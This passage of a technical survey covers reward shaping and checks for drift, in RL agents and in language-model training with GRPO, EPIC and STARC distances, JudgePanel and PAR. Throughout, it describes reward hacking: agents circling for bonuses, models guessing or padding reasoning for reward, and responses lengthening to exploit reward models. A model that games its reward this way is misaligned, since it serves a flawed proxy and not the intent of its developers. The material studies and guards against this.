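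Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting zero, because each update depends only on the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It scores each learner on the last step before a replacement, when the learner can benefit from a prediction it made one step earlier. With this addition, learners could fail the test at high rates, even though the performance measure had not changed.

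Similar failures appeared in a reinforcement-learning test where an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The agent has a discount factor of zero, so it should defect every time, but with population-based training it can learn to cooperate with its future self. Q-learning also failed some of the tests. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training caused earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

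ACWI probably keeps the incentive hidden under ordinary training. PPO treats the weights as fixed during each policy update, and raising them benefits the agent only in later batches, which the current returns don't include. An outer loop that selected whole agents by their combined reward could reveal the incentive, because it would favour agents that had raised their own weights. Selecting them by task return would remove most of that advantage, since a larger bonus would not improve an agent's score.

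Krueger and colleagues showed that changing the training procedure can reveal an incentive even when the reward stays the same. Their tests didn't involve shaping weights, so applying their result to ACWI is an argument by analogy. Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent two actions, one that earns more task reward and one that only raises its future shaping weights, and checking whether it ever learns to prefer the second.

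The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner between copies of the environment so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it caused. For shaping weights, one could rotate several agents among several weight networks. Context swapping worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender, so it might also fail in a realistic training run.

### When the task reward is wrong

Methods that adapt a bonus to task return assume that a higher return is better. Suppose the task reward R in the tomato gridworld is the faulty proxy. A curiosity bonus may lead the robot to the sprinkler, where R is high because all the tomatoes appear to be watered. ACWI would then tend to raise β around the sprinkler, and a bandit would favour whichever weight got the robot there most often. Both methods, working as designed, would make the robot learn the wrong behaviour sooner.

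Adaptation can also remove a shaping term that was keeping the agent on the intended objective. Suppose R in the glucose simulator mainly rewards saving money on insulin, and the designer adds a bonus for keeping glucose in the healthy range. The bonus lowers the measured task return because keeping glucose in that range takes more insulin. EIPO and the gradient rule for β would both respond by weakening the bonus, whereas a fixed weight chosen by hand would have kept it in place.

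A return-driven method can't distinguish a distracting bonus from one that corrects a mistake in the task reward R, because both lower the task return. As in the boat-race game, distinguishing them requires a measure from outside the reward, such as the patient's health. The problem is even more direct when a model computes its rewards from its own outputs, because there may be no separate task reward to adapt to.

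Choosing a better proxy helps but rarely removes the risk. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues (2022) found that a proxy is "unhackable" only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this definition too strict to be useful, since designers rarely know the true reward well enough to reproduce it. They instead call a policy reward hacking if it was optimised for a correlated proxy and does worse on the true reward than the old policy.

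The χ² penalty can limit the damage from a wrong R without identifying the mistake, because it keeps the agent close to behaviour that was already acceptable. But this conflicts with the purpose of an exploration bonus, which in a task with sparse rewards is to get the agent to states that its old policy almost never visits. Raising the visit rate of one such state from one in a million steps to one in a thousand adds about 1 to χ², and raising it to one in a hundred adds about 100. A penalty strong enough to prevent the robot from settling in the sprinkler could therefore also prevent an agent from learning to use a key it had found only once.

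## Checking a training run for drift

Because a penalty that prevents drift can also prevent useful exploration, designers often have to let the agent explore and then check that it still pursues the task. Some checks are possible before training, while others need the training log or further runs. Nearly all of them assume the task reward is correct, so finding errors in that reward requires a measure independent of it.

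### How much could the bonus cost?

Suppose the weighted bonus is never negative and never exceeds c per step. The best policy under the combined reward then loses at most c/(1 − γ) of task return compared with the best policy for the task. To prove this, let J be a policy's expected task return and B its expected discounted sum of bonuses. Let π* be the best policy for the task and π_c the best for the combined reward. Since J(π_c) + B(π_c) is at least J(π*) + B(π*),

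J(π*) − J(π_c) ≤ B(π_c) − B(π*) ≤ c/(1 − γ)

The last step holds because no policy can collect more than c at every step or less than zero in total.

For ACWI, the designer has to assume a maximum surprise, because Nguyen and Nguyen standardise the curiosity bonus but don't cap it. With a maximum surprise of 5, α = 0.001 and β at its ceiling of 2, c is 0.01. At γ = 0.99 the bound is then 1.0, which is as large as the whole reward for solving a MiniGrid task, so it is uninformative. With β at its floor of 0.1, the bound is 0.05.

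The bound is loose because it assumes that π_c collects the largest bonus at every step and π* collects none. In practice, an agent on its way to the goal also sees surprising things. Standardising makes a surprise of 5 at every step impossible, and it limits the bonus from an endless run to roughly 0.1 instead of 1.0. If no episode lasts longer than 100 steps, the bound is further multiplied by 0.63.

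Even so, no smaller bound holds in every environment. An agent might have to choose between finishing at once, for an intended reward just under c/(1 − γ), and pressing a button forever, for a shaping reward of c per step. Pressing the button would earn a slightly higher discounted total, but the agent would lose almost exactly as much intended reward as the bound allows.

A designer can also use the bound to choose a cap. Clipping the weighted bonus at 0.0005 per step when γ = 0.99, or at 0.00005 when γ = 0.999, limits the possible loss to 0.05 of task return. If the bonus can be negative, c is the difference between its largest and smallest values.

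The bound applies only to the best policy under the combined reward. An agent that stops improving before it reaches that policy can lose more than the bound. A bonus small enough to pass this check can still determine what the agent learns early in training, when it is the only reward the agent receives.

For a potential-based term, the best policy's loss is zero in theory, so only the code needs checking. Bahrpeyma points out that the cancellation behind this guarantee is easy to test because it either holds or doesn't. The test adds up the discounted bonuses in a recorded episode and compares the total with −Φ(s_0), assuming the potential is zero in the final state. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the code may be mixing old and new potentials or leaving out the penalty on the last move.

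### Searching for loops that pay

The bicycle's designers could have found the problem with their bonus before training by working out what a full circle earned. If a loop takes n steps and has a discounted reward of g, repeating it forever is worth

g/(1 − γⁿ)

Suppose a robot gets a weighted bonus of 0.02 each time it opens a drawer, and it can open and close the drawer every four steps. At γ = 0.99, doing this forever is worth about 0.51. Ignoring any bonuses on the way, a task reward of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth 0.61, so the robot should go and get it. If the reward is 80 steps away, it is worth only 0.45, and the robot gets a higher return by staying at the drawer. A designer who tests only starting positions near the goal would miss the problem.

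In a small environment, the designer can compute two exact solutions, one for the task reward alone and one for the combined reward. The difference between their scores on the task reward is the actual loss, which is more useful than a bound. If the environment is too large for this, the designer can train an agent on the bonus alone and watch its behavior. If the agent settles into a short loop, the formula gives that loop's value.

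The program can also search recorded episodes for states that the agent visited more than once and add up the bonuses between visits. This takes almost no computation but finds only loops that the agent has already travelled. The search also needs the environment's true state. In MiniGrid, the agent sees only part of the room and two places can look identical, so a search that compared observations could mistake a straight walk for a loop.

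Curiosity bonuses make the results harder to interpret because they usually shrink each time the agent repeats a loop. If the program freezes the bonus during the search, it may report loops whose bonus would disappear after a few hundred repetitions. Letting the bonus keep updating while an agent repeats the loop shows whether it fades. Finding no loop does not prove that none exists, since the search may have missed one.

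### What to log during training

Even when the program logs the task return and the bonus return separately, drift can look like useful exploration at first. The table gives invented averages per episode for two runs.

| Training steps | Run A: task | Run A: bonus | Run B: task | Run B: bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 200,000 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 300,000 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
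| 400,000 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 500,000 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

The combined return rises with every row in both runs, from 0.40 to 0.92 in run A and from 0.40 to 0.64 in run B. For the first 300,000 steps, both task returns fall while the bonuses grow, and nothing in the table distinguishes the runs. Run A's agent was exploring a part of the environment that later led to a better strategy, while run B's agent had found a source of bonuses and stayed there.

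A record of where the agent earns its bonuses can show earlier whether it is still exploring or has found a loop. If most of the bonus at 300,000 steps comes from places the agent has rarely visited, it is probably still exploring. If most comes from a few places it has visited thousands of times, it has probably found a loop. The program should identify places by position rather than by appearance where it can, because a television showing random pixels looks new on every visit.

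The log should also record the unweighted bonus and the weight separately. If the weighted bonus halves, the agent's surroundings may have become familiar, or β may have halved. When the weight varies between states, its overall average hides too much. It is more useful to log the shares of states where the weight is at its floor and at its ceiling, and the average weight at each stage of the task. In DoorKey, averages for the stages before and after the door opens would show whether ACWI's weight is high during the search for the key, as its designers intended.

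A designer can't tell from any of these records when to stop a run. For example, stopping when the task return has been below half its previous best for 200,000 steps would eventually end run B, but it would also end a useful run with a long enough exploration phase. Saving the policy whenever its task return reaches a new high keeps the best version available even if the designer stops the run too late.

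### Removing the bonus

After training, the designer can set the bonus to zero and continue training the agent. A second copy should continue training with the bonus for the same number of steps, because an agent may improve from more training alone.

If the copy without the bonus soon earns more task return, the bonus was probably holding the agent back. If the two copies do equally well, the bonus is doing no measurable harm at that point, though it may have done harm earlier. For example, an agent that learned to ride in circles for the bonus may keep circling after the bonus is removed, because no small change in its steering earns any reward.

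A fall in task return after the removal is harder to interpret. The agent may still need the bonus, or its value network may have become inaccurate because it was trained on rewards that included the bonus. To reduce this inaccuracy, the program can temporarily hold the policy fixed and train only the value network on the new rewards. Removing the bonus in the middle of training is a less fair test. In run A, removing it at 300,000 steps could have stopped the exploration just before it led to a higher task return.

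Comparing the run with one trained from scratch on only the task reward shows whether the bonus helped at all. Bonuses made agents worse than this baseline in many Atari games, so it isn't a lower bound in general, although Nguyen and Nguyen call it one. The baseline is easy to beat when rewards are sparse, because an agent without a bonus may never find the reward. Beating it then shows that the bonus helped the agent explore, but a smaller bonus might have worked better.

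Comparing the adaptive method with the best fixed weight shows whether adapting the weight helped. The designer should choose the fixed weight using one set of random seeds and make the comparison on another. Otherwise, the fixed weight's score will be biased upward, because the weight was chosen partly for its luck on those seeds. If five weights are equally good, the highest of their five average scores will typically be more than one standard error too high.

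The designer can also test the learned weights themselves by freezing the final weight network and training a new agent with it from scratch. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), gives a reason to try this. In a simulated maze, they used a method that learns a reward function and a policy together from an expert's demonstrations. The policy trained alongside the reward earned an average return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward earned only −27.3. The learned reward was adequate in the places the first policy visited but not in those a beginner visited. If a new agent fails with ACWI's final weights, however, that would not prove drift, because weights near 0.1 may suit an expert but give a beginner too little help.

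### A deliberately misleading bonus

An adaptive method that has only received reasonable bonuses may look safe because it has never been tested on a harmful one. Hu, Wang and colleagues included harmful shaping terms in their experiments for this reason. The test is informative only if an agent with a fixed weight fails on the same bonus, since otherwise the adaptive method had nothing to correct.

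The bonus should match the weakness being tested. For a method based on correlation, such as ACWI, a bonus for being in an easy room would test whether the method can distinguish a useful bonus from one that merely accompanies success. A button that produces random images tests how the method handles noise. Moving the goal halfway through training makes a previously helpful bonus misleading, which tests how quickly the weight adjusts when a correlation breaks.

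The designer should record how far the weight falls, how long it takes, and how much task return the agent loses in the meantime. For ACWI, repeating the test with bonuses of different sizes shows how large a bad bonus must be before the weight's floor of 0.1 matters.

These runs also test the checks. If the log and the removal test miss a problem that the designer introduced on purpose, they will probably miss one that arose by accident. Passing shows only that they can detect problems with those particular bonuses, and they could still miss a subtler one.

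### How many runs are enough?

Drift may affect only some runs, because it can depend on what an agent happens to find first. If it affects one run in five, there is a 33% chance that none of five runs will show it, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Five runs without drift are statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 45%.

Nguyen and Nguyen report average returns and bonus sizes over five seeds. An average can hide a single bad run. For example, if four runs score 0.9 and one scores 0, the average is 0.72, which looks like mediocre learning in all five. Plotting each run separately would show the failure.

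Comparing two methods also takes more seeds than one might expect. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2. With five seeds per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.13, so a true difference of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from noise. It takes 32 seeds per method to reduce the standard error to 0.05.

### Comparing the rewards directly

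The checks that involve training evaluate a reward by how an agent trained on it behaves. Gleave and colleagues point out that an agent may fail with the right reward because the learning algorithm failed, and may also succeed with a wrong reward. For example, suppose the designer prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if the way to A is blocked, it goes to C instead of B.

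They therefore proposed a distance between two reward functions that requires no training, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Subtracting one reward from the other would not work, because potential-based shaping can change every number without changing the best policy. EPIC first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

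Here S and S' are random states, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. Adding 1 to the potential of s lowers both the reward for every move out of s and the average of those rewards by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The term with s' cancels the potential on arrival in the same way.

EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen sample of transitions. The distance is

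D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance between two reward functions is 0 when they differ only by a potential-based term and a positive scale factor, 0.71 when their standard forms are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are opposites.

For example, suppose an agent can move between states A and B or stay where it is. The task reward is 1 for each step it stays in B and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is to go to B and stay. The table gives the distance between the task reward and several combined rewards, with γ = 0.99 and all four transitions weighted equally.

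| Added bonus | Best policy | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for moving from A to B | Go to B and stay | 0.23 |
| 2 for moving from A to B | Go to B and stay | 0.45 |
| 3 for moving from A to B | Move back and forth | 0.58 |
| Potential-based, with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 3 | Go to B and stay | 0 |

With a bonus of 3, the agent averages a reward of 1.5 per step by moving back and forth, compared with 1 for staying in B. EPIC correctly gives the potential-based bonus a distance of 0, even though that bonus also adds nearly 3 to the reward for moving to B. But the distance grows smoothly as the one-sided bonus rises from 1 to 3, while the best policy changes abruptly just above 2, so no value of the distance marks the point where a bonus becomes harmful.

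Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on the task return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward:

loss ≤ 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the task reward. K is large if the sample contains few of the transitions that the two best policies make. In the two-state example with a bonus of 3, the limit is well over 1,000, although no policy can earn a task return above 100. The limit is therefore more useful for showing that the loss vanishes as D approaches 0 than for calculating the loss in a particular case.

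EPIC is well suited to shaping because the designer has the task reward R and can compare it directly with R + βF. When the bonus changes during training, the designer can freeze a copy at intervals and plot the distance between the two rewards over time.

The measured distance depends heavily on the choice of transitions. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward they designed to make the method fail. It was identical to the true reward in their maze except near one "mirage" state behind a wall, where it gave more reward than the goal did. On transitions from an agent that moved at random, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than the 0.036 for a learned reward that trained agents well. Yet agents trained on the mirage reward did very badly, with an average return of −30.4. With a mixture of random and expert transitions, which covered more of the maze, the distance rose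 to 0.397.

Exploration bonuses are vulnerable to the same problem because they send the agent to states missing from earlier data. A sample can also miss the task reward when that reward is sparse. If one transition in 10,000 carries it, a random sample of 5,000 transitions has a 61% chance of containing none. The task reward is then zero throughout the sample, so the correlation is undefined. Collecting every transition would solve both problems, but *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this is feasible only in small environments.

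### STARC and what EPIC misses

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) identifies other faults in EPIC. EPIC can report a positive distance between reward functions that rank all policies identically. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in either state, while the other gives 2 in the first and 0 in the second. Both give the action an average reward of 1, so the difference can't affect which policy is best, but EPIC counts it. EPIC can also count differences on transitions that are impossible in the environment, such as a jump from one end of a maze to the other.

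STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that avoid these faults by taking into account how the environment works. One version converts each reward to the standard form

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

where S' is the next state that the environment actually produces, and V is the expected return of some fixed policy under R, such as one that moves at random. The program divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two. In the two-state example, where every transition is possible and nothing is random, this gives the same standard forms as EPIC.

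Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. When loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies' returns, a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance guarantees a large loss for some pair of policies. EPIC has neither guarantee under this measure of loss.

The STARC distance correlated moderately better than EPIC with the loss from optimising the wrong reward (0.856 compared with 0.778). The test used 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with only 32 states and 4 actions each.

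Estimates in larger environments can be far off. In Reacher, where a simulated arm has to reach a target, Skalse and colleagues added a random potential-based term to the true reward. The correct distance was 0, but they estimated about 0.90. They attribute the error to summing absolute values, which turns all sampling noise into extra distance. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target and 1.71 for a reversed reward.

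A designer who measured 0.90 for a new bonus might therefore conclude that it was harmful when it was safe. The designer can guard against this by first estimating the distance for several random potential-based terms and treating the results as the zero point. A bonus that scores no higher than these terms may still be harmful, because the noise can hide a real difference.

### Subtracting the harmless part

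A related approach splits a reward into a potential-based part and a remainder. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* for agents that must handle errors in their reward. In that setting, a hypothetical adversary searches for the worst plausible reward, and part of the search can be wasted on changes that do not affect the ranking of policies.

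Their simplest example has one decision between two actions that lead to the same state. A potential-based term adds the same amount to both rewards, so only the difference between the rewards matters. Rewards of 0.8 and 0.3 are equivalent to 0.6 and 0.1, and the program can represent both pairs as 0.5 and 0. For larger tasks, they train a network Φ so that subtracting γΦ(s') − Φ(s) from the reward makes the result as small as possible by a chosen measure. The policy then trains on this smaller reward.

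The same subtraction would make the size bound much tighter if it were applied to a bonus instead of a whole reward, because only the remainder can change the best policy. Suppose the agent in the two-state example gains 3 for moving from A to B and loses 2.8 for moving back. The bonus ranges from −2.8 to 3, a difference of 5.8, which gives a bound of 580 at γ = 0.99. A potential of 0 for A and 3.03 for B accounts for almost all of the bonus. The remainder ranges from 0 to 0.23, which lowers the bound to 23. Liu and colleagues did not use their method this way.

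They tested whether the potential-based part affects learning by training a simulated two-legged robot, Walker2d, on disturbed rewards and scoring it on the original one. With the potential-based part removed, the average return was −188. As they added it back in quarters, the return fell to −197, −207, −252 and finally −260. Subtracting a random potential gave −226, but results varied so much between runs that this may have been no better than subtracting nothing. All of these scores are very poor, since the same methods earned around 3,000 without the disturbance. The experiment therefore only compares agents that performed badly, but it supports the point that a term can slow learning even if it leaves the best policy unchanged.

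The subtraction is an imperfect check for drift. The network learns from the current policy's data, so the remainder is unreliable in states the agent hasn't visited. The convergence proof also relies on an assumption that neural networks don't satisfy. Some of the remainder may be harmless, including rewards on impossible transitions. A large remainder is therefore a reason to examine the bonus, but it doesn't prove that the bonus has changed the best policy.

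### Checking the task reward from outside

An agent can pass all these checks while pursuing the wrong goal. The boat that circled through the same targets would have passed them, because it trained on the task reward itself.

Bahrpeyma stresses that the guarantee for potential-based shaping holds only if the task reward is known and correct. When a learned reward model replaces an objective that nobody can measure directly, its scores may become inaccurate as the agent's behaviour moves away from the model's training data. For such cases he recommends evaluating on data held out from training and combining several reward models.

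The outside measure should record something the designer wants but the reward doesn't contain, such as completed laps in the boat race or journey times for a traffic controller. If no such number exists, people can watch recorded episodes without knowing which training method produced them. If 5% of episodes contain the unwanted behaviour, a random sample needs 59 episodes to have a 95% chance of including it. It also helps to watch the episodes with the highest task returns, because an agent that exploits a faulty reward tends to score well on it.

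Changing the environment can also reveal what the agent has learned to pursue. In Gleave and colleagues' example, an agent with the wrong ranking behaves perfectly until state A becomes unreachable. A designer can block the usual route or move the goal and see whether the agent finds another way to do the task. An agent that fails this test may only have memorised a route, so the designer still has to watch what it does instead.

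The outside measure stays independent only if the designer doesn't use it to choose the bonus, the weight or the final policy. Someone who trains 20 agents and keeps the one that people rate highest has selected partly for behaviour that looks good to those people. The final check needs different raters or a measure that wasn't used to select the agent.

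## Shaping terms and self-generated rewards in language-model training

Developers who train language models often add rewards for length or format to the task reward, which may itself be another model's estimate of what people want. In some recent methods, the model being trained generates its own reward, and nothing outside the model checks its answers.

The agent is the language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). An episode is one response. In mathematics and programming, a program usually checks the final answer and gives a task reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. For open-ended requests, a reward model fitted to human preferences scores the whole response.

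GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. Many training runs also include a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Terms for length, format and reasoning steps

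A length penalty can make guessing earn more reward than reasoning. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems when it reasons for 2,000 tokens and 30% when it answers in 50. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.0003 per token, reasoning earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average and guessing earns 0.3 − 0.015 = 0.285, so guessing is the better policy. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, reasoning earns 0.32 and guessing about 0.30. But this only raises the penalty at which guessing becomes better. At 0.0004 per token, reasoning earns 0.16 and guessing still earns about 0.29.

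A format reward, such as one for putting the final answer in a box, rarely conflicts with correctness, because the model can put a correct answer in a box too. The risk comes early in training. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one has the right format, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct one. The size of the format reward makes no difference in such a group, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The model may therefore learn to produce correctly formatted guesses before it learns to solve problems.

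Scores for individual reasoning steps can reward padding. If a second model scores each step and the program adds up the scores, 20 steps at 0.9 each add 18 to the reward and 5 add 4.5, while a correct final answer adds only 1. The program could instead use a potential-based term that rewards each step for the change in the estimated chance of success. With no discounting and a final potential of zero, padding adds no reward, but the term also cancels out of GRPO's comparison, so it can't help the model learn.

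*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that checking only the final answer can reward invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right result, so there is still a reason to score the reasoning steps.

### An entropy term that makes mistakes optimal

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and designers often reward it to keep an agent trying different things. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) analyses a version that depends only on a problem's success rate ρ, the probability that the model answers it correctly.

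They first show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the quantity it maximises. With many answers per problem and one update per batch, GRPO follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√ρ) instead of ρ. Both are highest at ρ = 1, so the division changes how the model learns but not what it should aim for. They then add an entropy term, so that the objective for each problem becomes

2·arcsin(√ρ) + λH(ρ), where H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

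H is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, and largest when it succeeds half the time. The term shifts effort from problems the model has nearly mastered to those it still gets wrong. The term's weight, λ, determines whether perfect success remains the best outcome.

| Success rate | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 1.7 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.264 | 2.611 | 2.749 | 2.957 |
| 80% | 2.715 | 2.965 | 3.065 | 3.215 |
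| 90% | 2.823 | 2.986 | 3.051 | 3.148 |
| 95% | 2.889 | 2.988 | 3.028 | 3.088 |
| 100% | 3.142 | 3.142 | 3.142 | 3.142 |

At λ = 2, the score is highest at a success rate of about 76%, and a rate of 80% scores higher than 100%. The optimum has therefore changed, as it did in the example of the bicycle that rode in circles.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues put the limit for λ at about 1.5, although a 100% success rate still maximizes the objective until λ reaches about 1.85. Between these values, the objective has a second, lower peak. At λ = 1.7, it rises until the model succeeds about 82% of the time, then falls, and recovers only near 100%. A model that improves by small steps would stop at the lower peak, a problem we would miss if we checked only where the maximum lies.

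The effect is also visible in the update. The entropy term multiplies GRPO's update for each problem by

1 − λ√(ρ(1 − ρ)) ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))

With λ = 2 and seven of eight answers correct, this factor is −0.29, so training makes the correct answers less likely and the wrong one more likely.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues mention that shifting the optimum away from perfect success might avoid overfitting to the training problems, but they did not test this. Their experiments used λ = 1, where perfect success is still best. They trained a small model on sums such as a × b + c × d, and the entropy term gave the best single-attempt accuracy of the methods they compared. Methods that directly reward at least one correct answer among several did better when the model had many attempts.

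A related method multiplies GRPO's update by 1 − ρ, which also favours hard problems but keeps the maximum at 100%. Thrampoulidis and colleagues tried it on competition mathematics with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, the method's accuracy was 10.2% with one attempt per problem, against 11.4% for plain GRPO, but with 256 attempts it solved 70.0% of the problems, against 63.3%. On AIME 2025, it was slightly worse with both one attempt and 256. Each set has only 30 problems, so the gain at 256 attempts is two problems. The results suggest that encouraging variety can somewhat reduce accuracy on the first attempt, while the benefit over many attempts is uncertain.

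### Adjusting several weights during training

When a model trains on several rewards at once, some rewards reach their maximum much sooner than others. *JudgePanel* trains a 14-billion-parameter model to compare two answers by writing a discussion between several imaginary evaluators. The model receives separate rewards for a correct verdict, a productive discussion, an efficient discussion and the right format. The format reward levels off after about 50 steps, while the others keep rising.

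The program compares each reward's recent average with a target and calls the difference δ. It then computes a target weight

w_target = w(1 + αδ)

where α is 0.5 if the reward is below its target and 0.1 if it is above. Every five steps, the program replaces the weight with a moving average made up of 30% of the old weight and 70% of the clipped target.

The weight for a correct verdict starts at 5 and can rise to 10. If the average verdict reward stays at 0.75, against a target of 0.95, each update raises the weight by 7%, and after ten updates it is about 9.8. If the average format reward reaches 1, against a target of 0.99, each update lowers its weight by 0.07%, and the weight would take about 5,000 steps to fall by half.

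In this example, the rule works mainly by raising the weights of rewards that lag behind. If a reward stays below its target, its weight rises towards its ceiling, whether or not the larger weight helps. EIPO does the reverse, weakening the bonus when task performance is poor. The rule can do harm if the model can't reach an auxiliary reward's target without giving worse verdicts. *JudgePanel* reduces this risk by giving the verdict reward the highest ceiling and by making most of the discussion and efficiency rewards depend on a correct verdict. For example, a discussion that turns a correct majority into a wrong verdict earns −0.3 for efficiency.

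The table shows the accuracy of the finished judges on two benchmarks.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example discussions only | 89.53% | 83.77% |
| Then GRPO, fixed weights | 87.45% | 83.98% |
| Then GRPO, adaptive weights | 89.98% | 85.64% |
| Then GDPO, fixed weights | 89.74% | 84.98% |
| Then GDPO, adaptive weights | 91.33% | 87.54% |

Adaptive weights helped with both algorithms on both benchmarks. With GRPO and fixed weights, reinforcement learning lowered accuracy on RewardBench by about two points compared with imitation alone. Combining the rewards badly can thus make verdicts less accurate, although the comparison doesn't show which reward was responsible.

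It also doesn't show that the weights had to change during training, since the weights on the lagging rewards may have reached their ceilings within the first 50 or 100 steps. A run with those weights fixed at their ceilings from the start would test this.

GDPO, the variant that standardises each reward separately, has another problem when a reward has almost levelled off. If seven of eight responses have perfect format and one has a trivial slip, that response gets a format advantage of −2.65, however small the slip. Suppose it is also one of four responses with the correct verdict, and wrong verdicts get no reward. Its verdict advantage is then +1. With the starting weights of 5 for verdict and 2 for format, the weighted advantages add up to 5 − 5.3 = −0.3, so training would make a correct response slightly less likely. With a verdict weight of 10, the total is +4.7. Raising the verdict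 weight can therefore protect correct responses even when the format weight barely falls.

*JudgePanel* contrasts its rule with a 2026 method by Lu and colleagues, which adjusts the weights to explore trade-offs between objectives. One version of that method needs a separate gradient for each objective, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. *JudgePanel* needs only the average of each reward. But conflicts between two rewards can be detected from their gradients, as in the one-step rule for β, and not from their averages.

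### Limiting a reward model's score

Reward models tend to be least reliable for responses with unusually high scores, because training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates. Fu and colleagues studied ways to transform the score so that the model gains little from pushing it to extremes. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

r = sigmoid(score − reference score), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

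The reference score is the score of a response from the model before reinforcement learning. A response that matches it gets a reward of 0.5. Raising the score by 1 from there adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 5 above the reference adds only 0.011. The model can still learn quickly at the start, and later it gains little reward from extreme scores.

The transformation keeps the order of any two responses to the same prompt, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy always scores 2 above the reference, while another scores 6 above it half the time and equals it otherwise. The second has the higher average score, 3 compared with 2, but after the transformation it averages 0.75 and the first averages 0.88. PAR therefore favours reliable improvement over occasional very high scores. It is designed to change the objective by transforming the reward rather than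 adding a term to it, so policy invariance is not the right test for it.

PAR also makes the KL penalty more effective. The reward starts at an average of about 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so the best policy's total penalty can't be more than 0.5. At a rate of 0.01 per unit of KL divergence, this limits the divergence to 50. If an unbounded reward rose by 20, the same rate would allow a divergence of up to 2,000.

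Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other remedies by training a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the trained model's responses against those of the starting model. The win rates below correct for DeepSeek-V3's preference for longer responses, and 50% means no improvement.

| Method | Change to the reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
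| Starting model | None | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unshaped score | None | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN | Removes the part of the score that correlates with length | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Clip | Keeps the score within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Minmax | Rescales the score by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
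| PAR | Sigmoid of the difference from a reference | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on the unshaped score more than doubled the length of the responses, although nobody had added a reward for length. The score kept rising, but the responses were worse than the starting model's in almost every comparison. Fu and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues (2023), who found that length could account for much of the apparent improvement from training on human feedback.

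ODIN produced the longest responses, although it is designed to remove the influence of length on reward. Its reward model learns separate scores for quality and length, and training uses only the quality score. The result doesn't show why ODIN failed, but a quality score that is uncorrelated with length in past data may become correlated with it once a model is trained to maximise that score.

Clip also failed even though it limits the reward, possibly because its limits move with the running mean, so the ceiling rises as scores rise. PAR's ceiling depends on a fixed reference. But Minmax also has moving limits and did almost as well as PAR, so moving limits can't be the whole explanation.

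PAR's benefit depends on the learning algorithm. It helped consistently with PPO and a similar method, which both train a value network, but less with GRPO, which doesn't. Fu and colleagues think this supports their view that large rewards cause much of their harm by making value estimates unstable. If so, some of what looks like exploitation of the reward model may be a failure of the learning algorithm, and a better reward model alone might not fix it.

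PAR can't correct a reward model that prefers a bad response to a good one, because it preserves the model's ranking. It mainly gives the designer more time to stop training. Fu and colleagues found that the win rate stayed high around the point where the training reward levelled off, so they suggest treating that point as a signal to stop.

### Rewards that a model draws from itself

A reward model is based on human judgements, but some methods use no outside judgement during training and reward a language model for being confident or for agreeing with itself.

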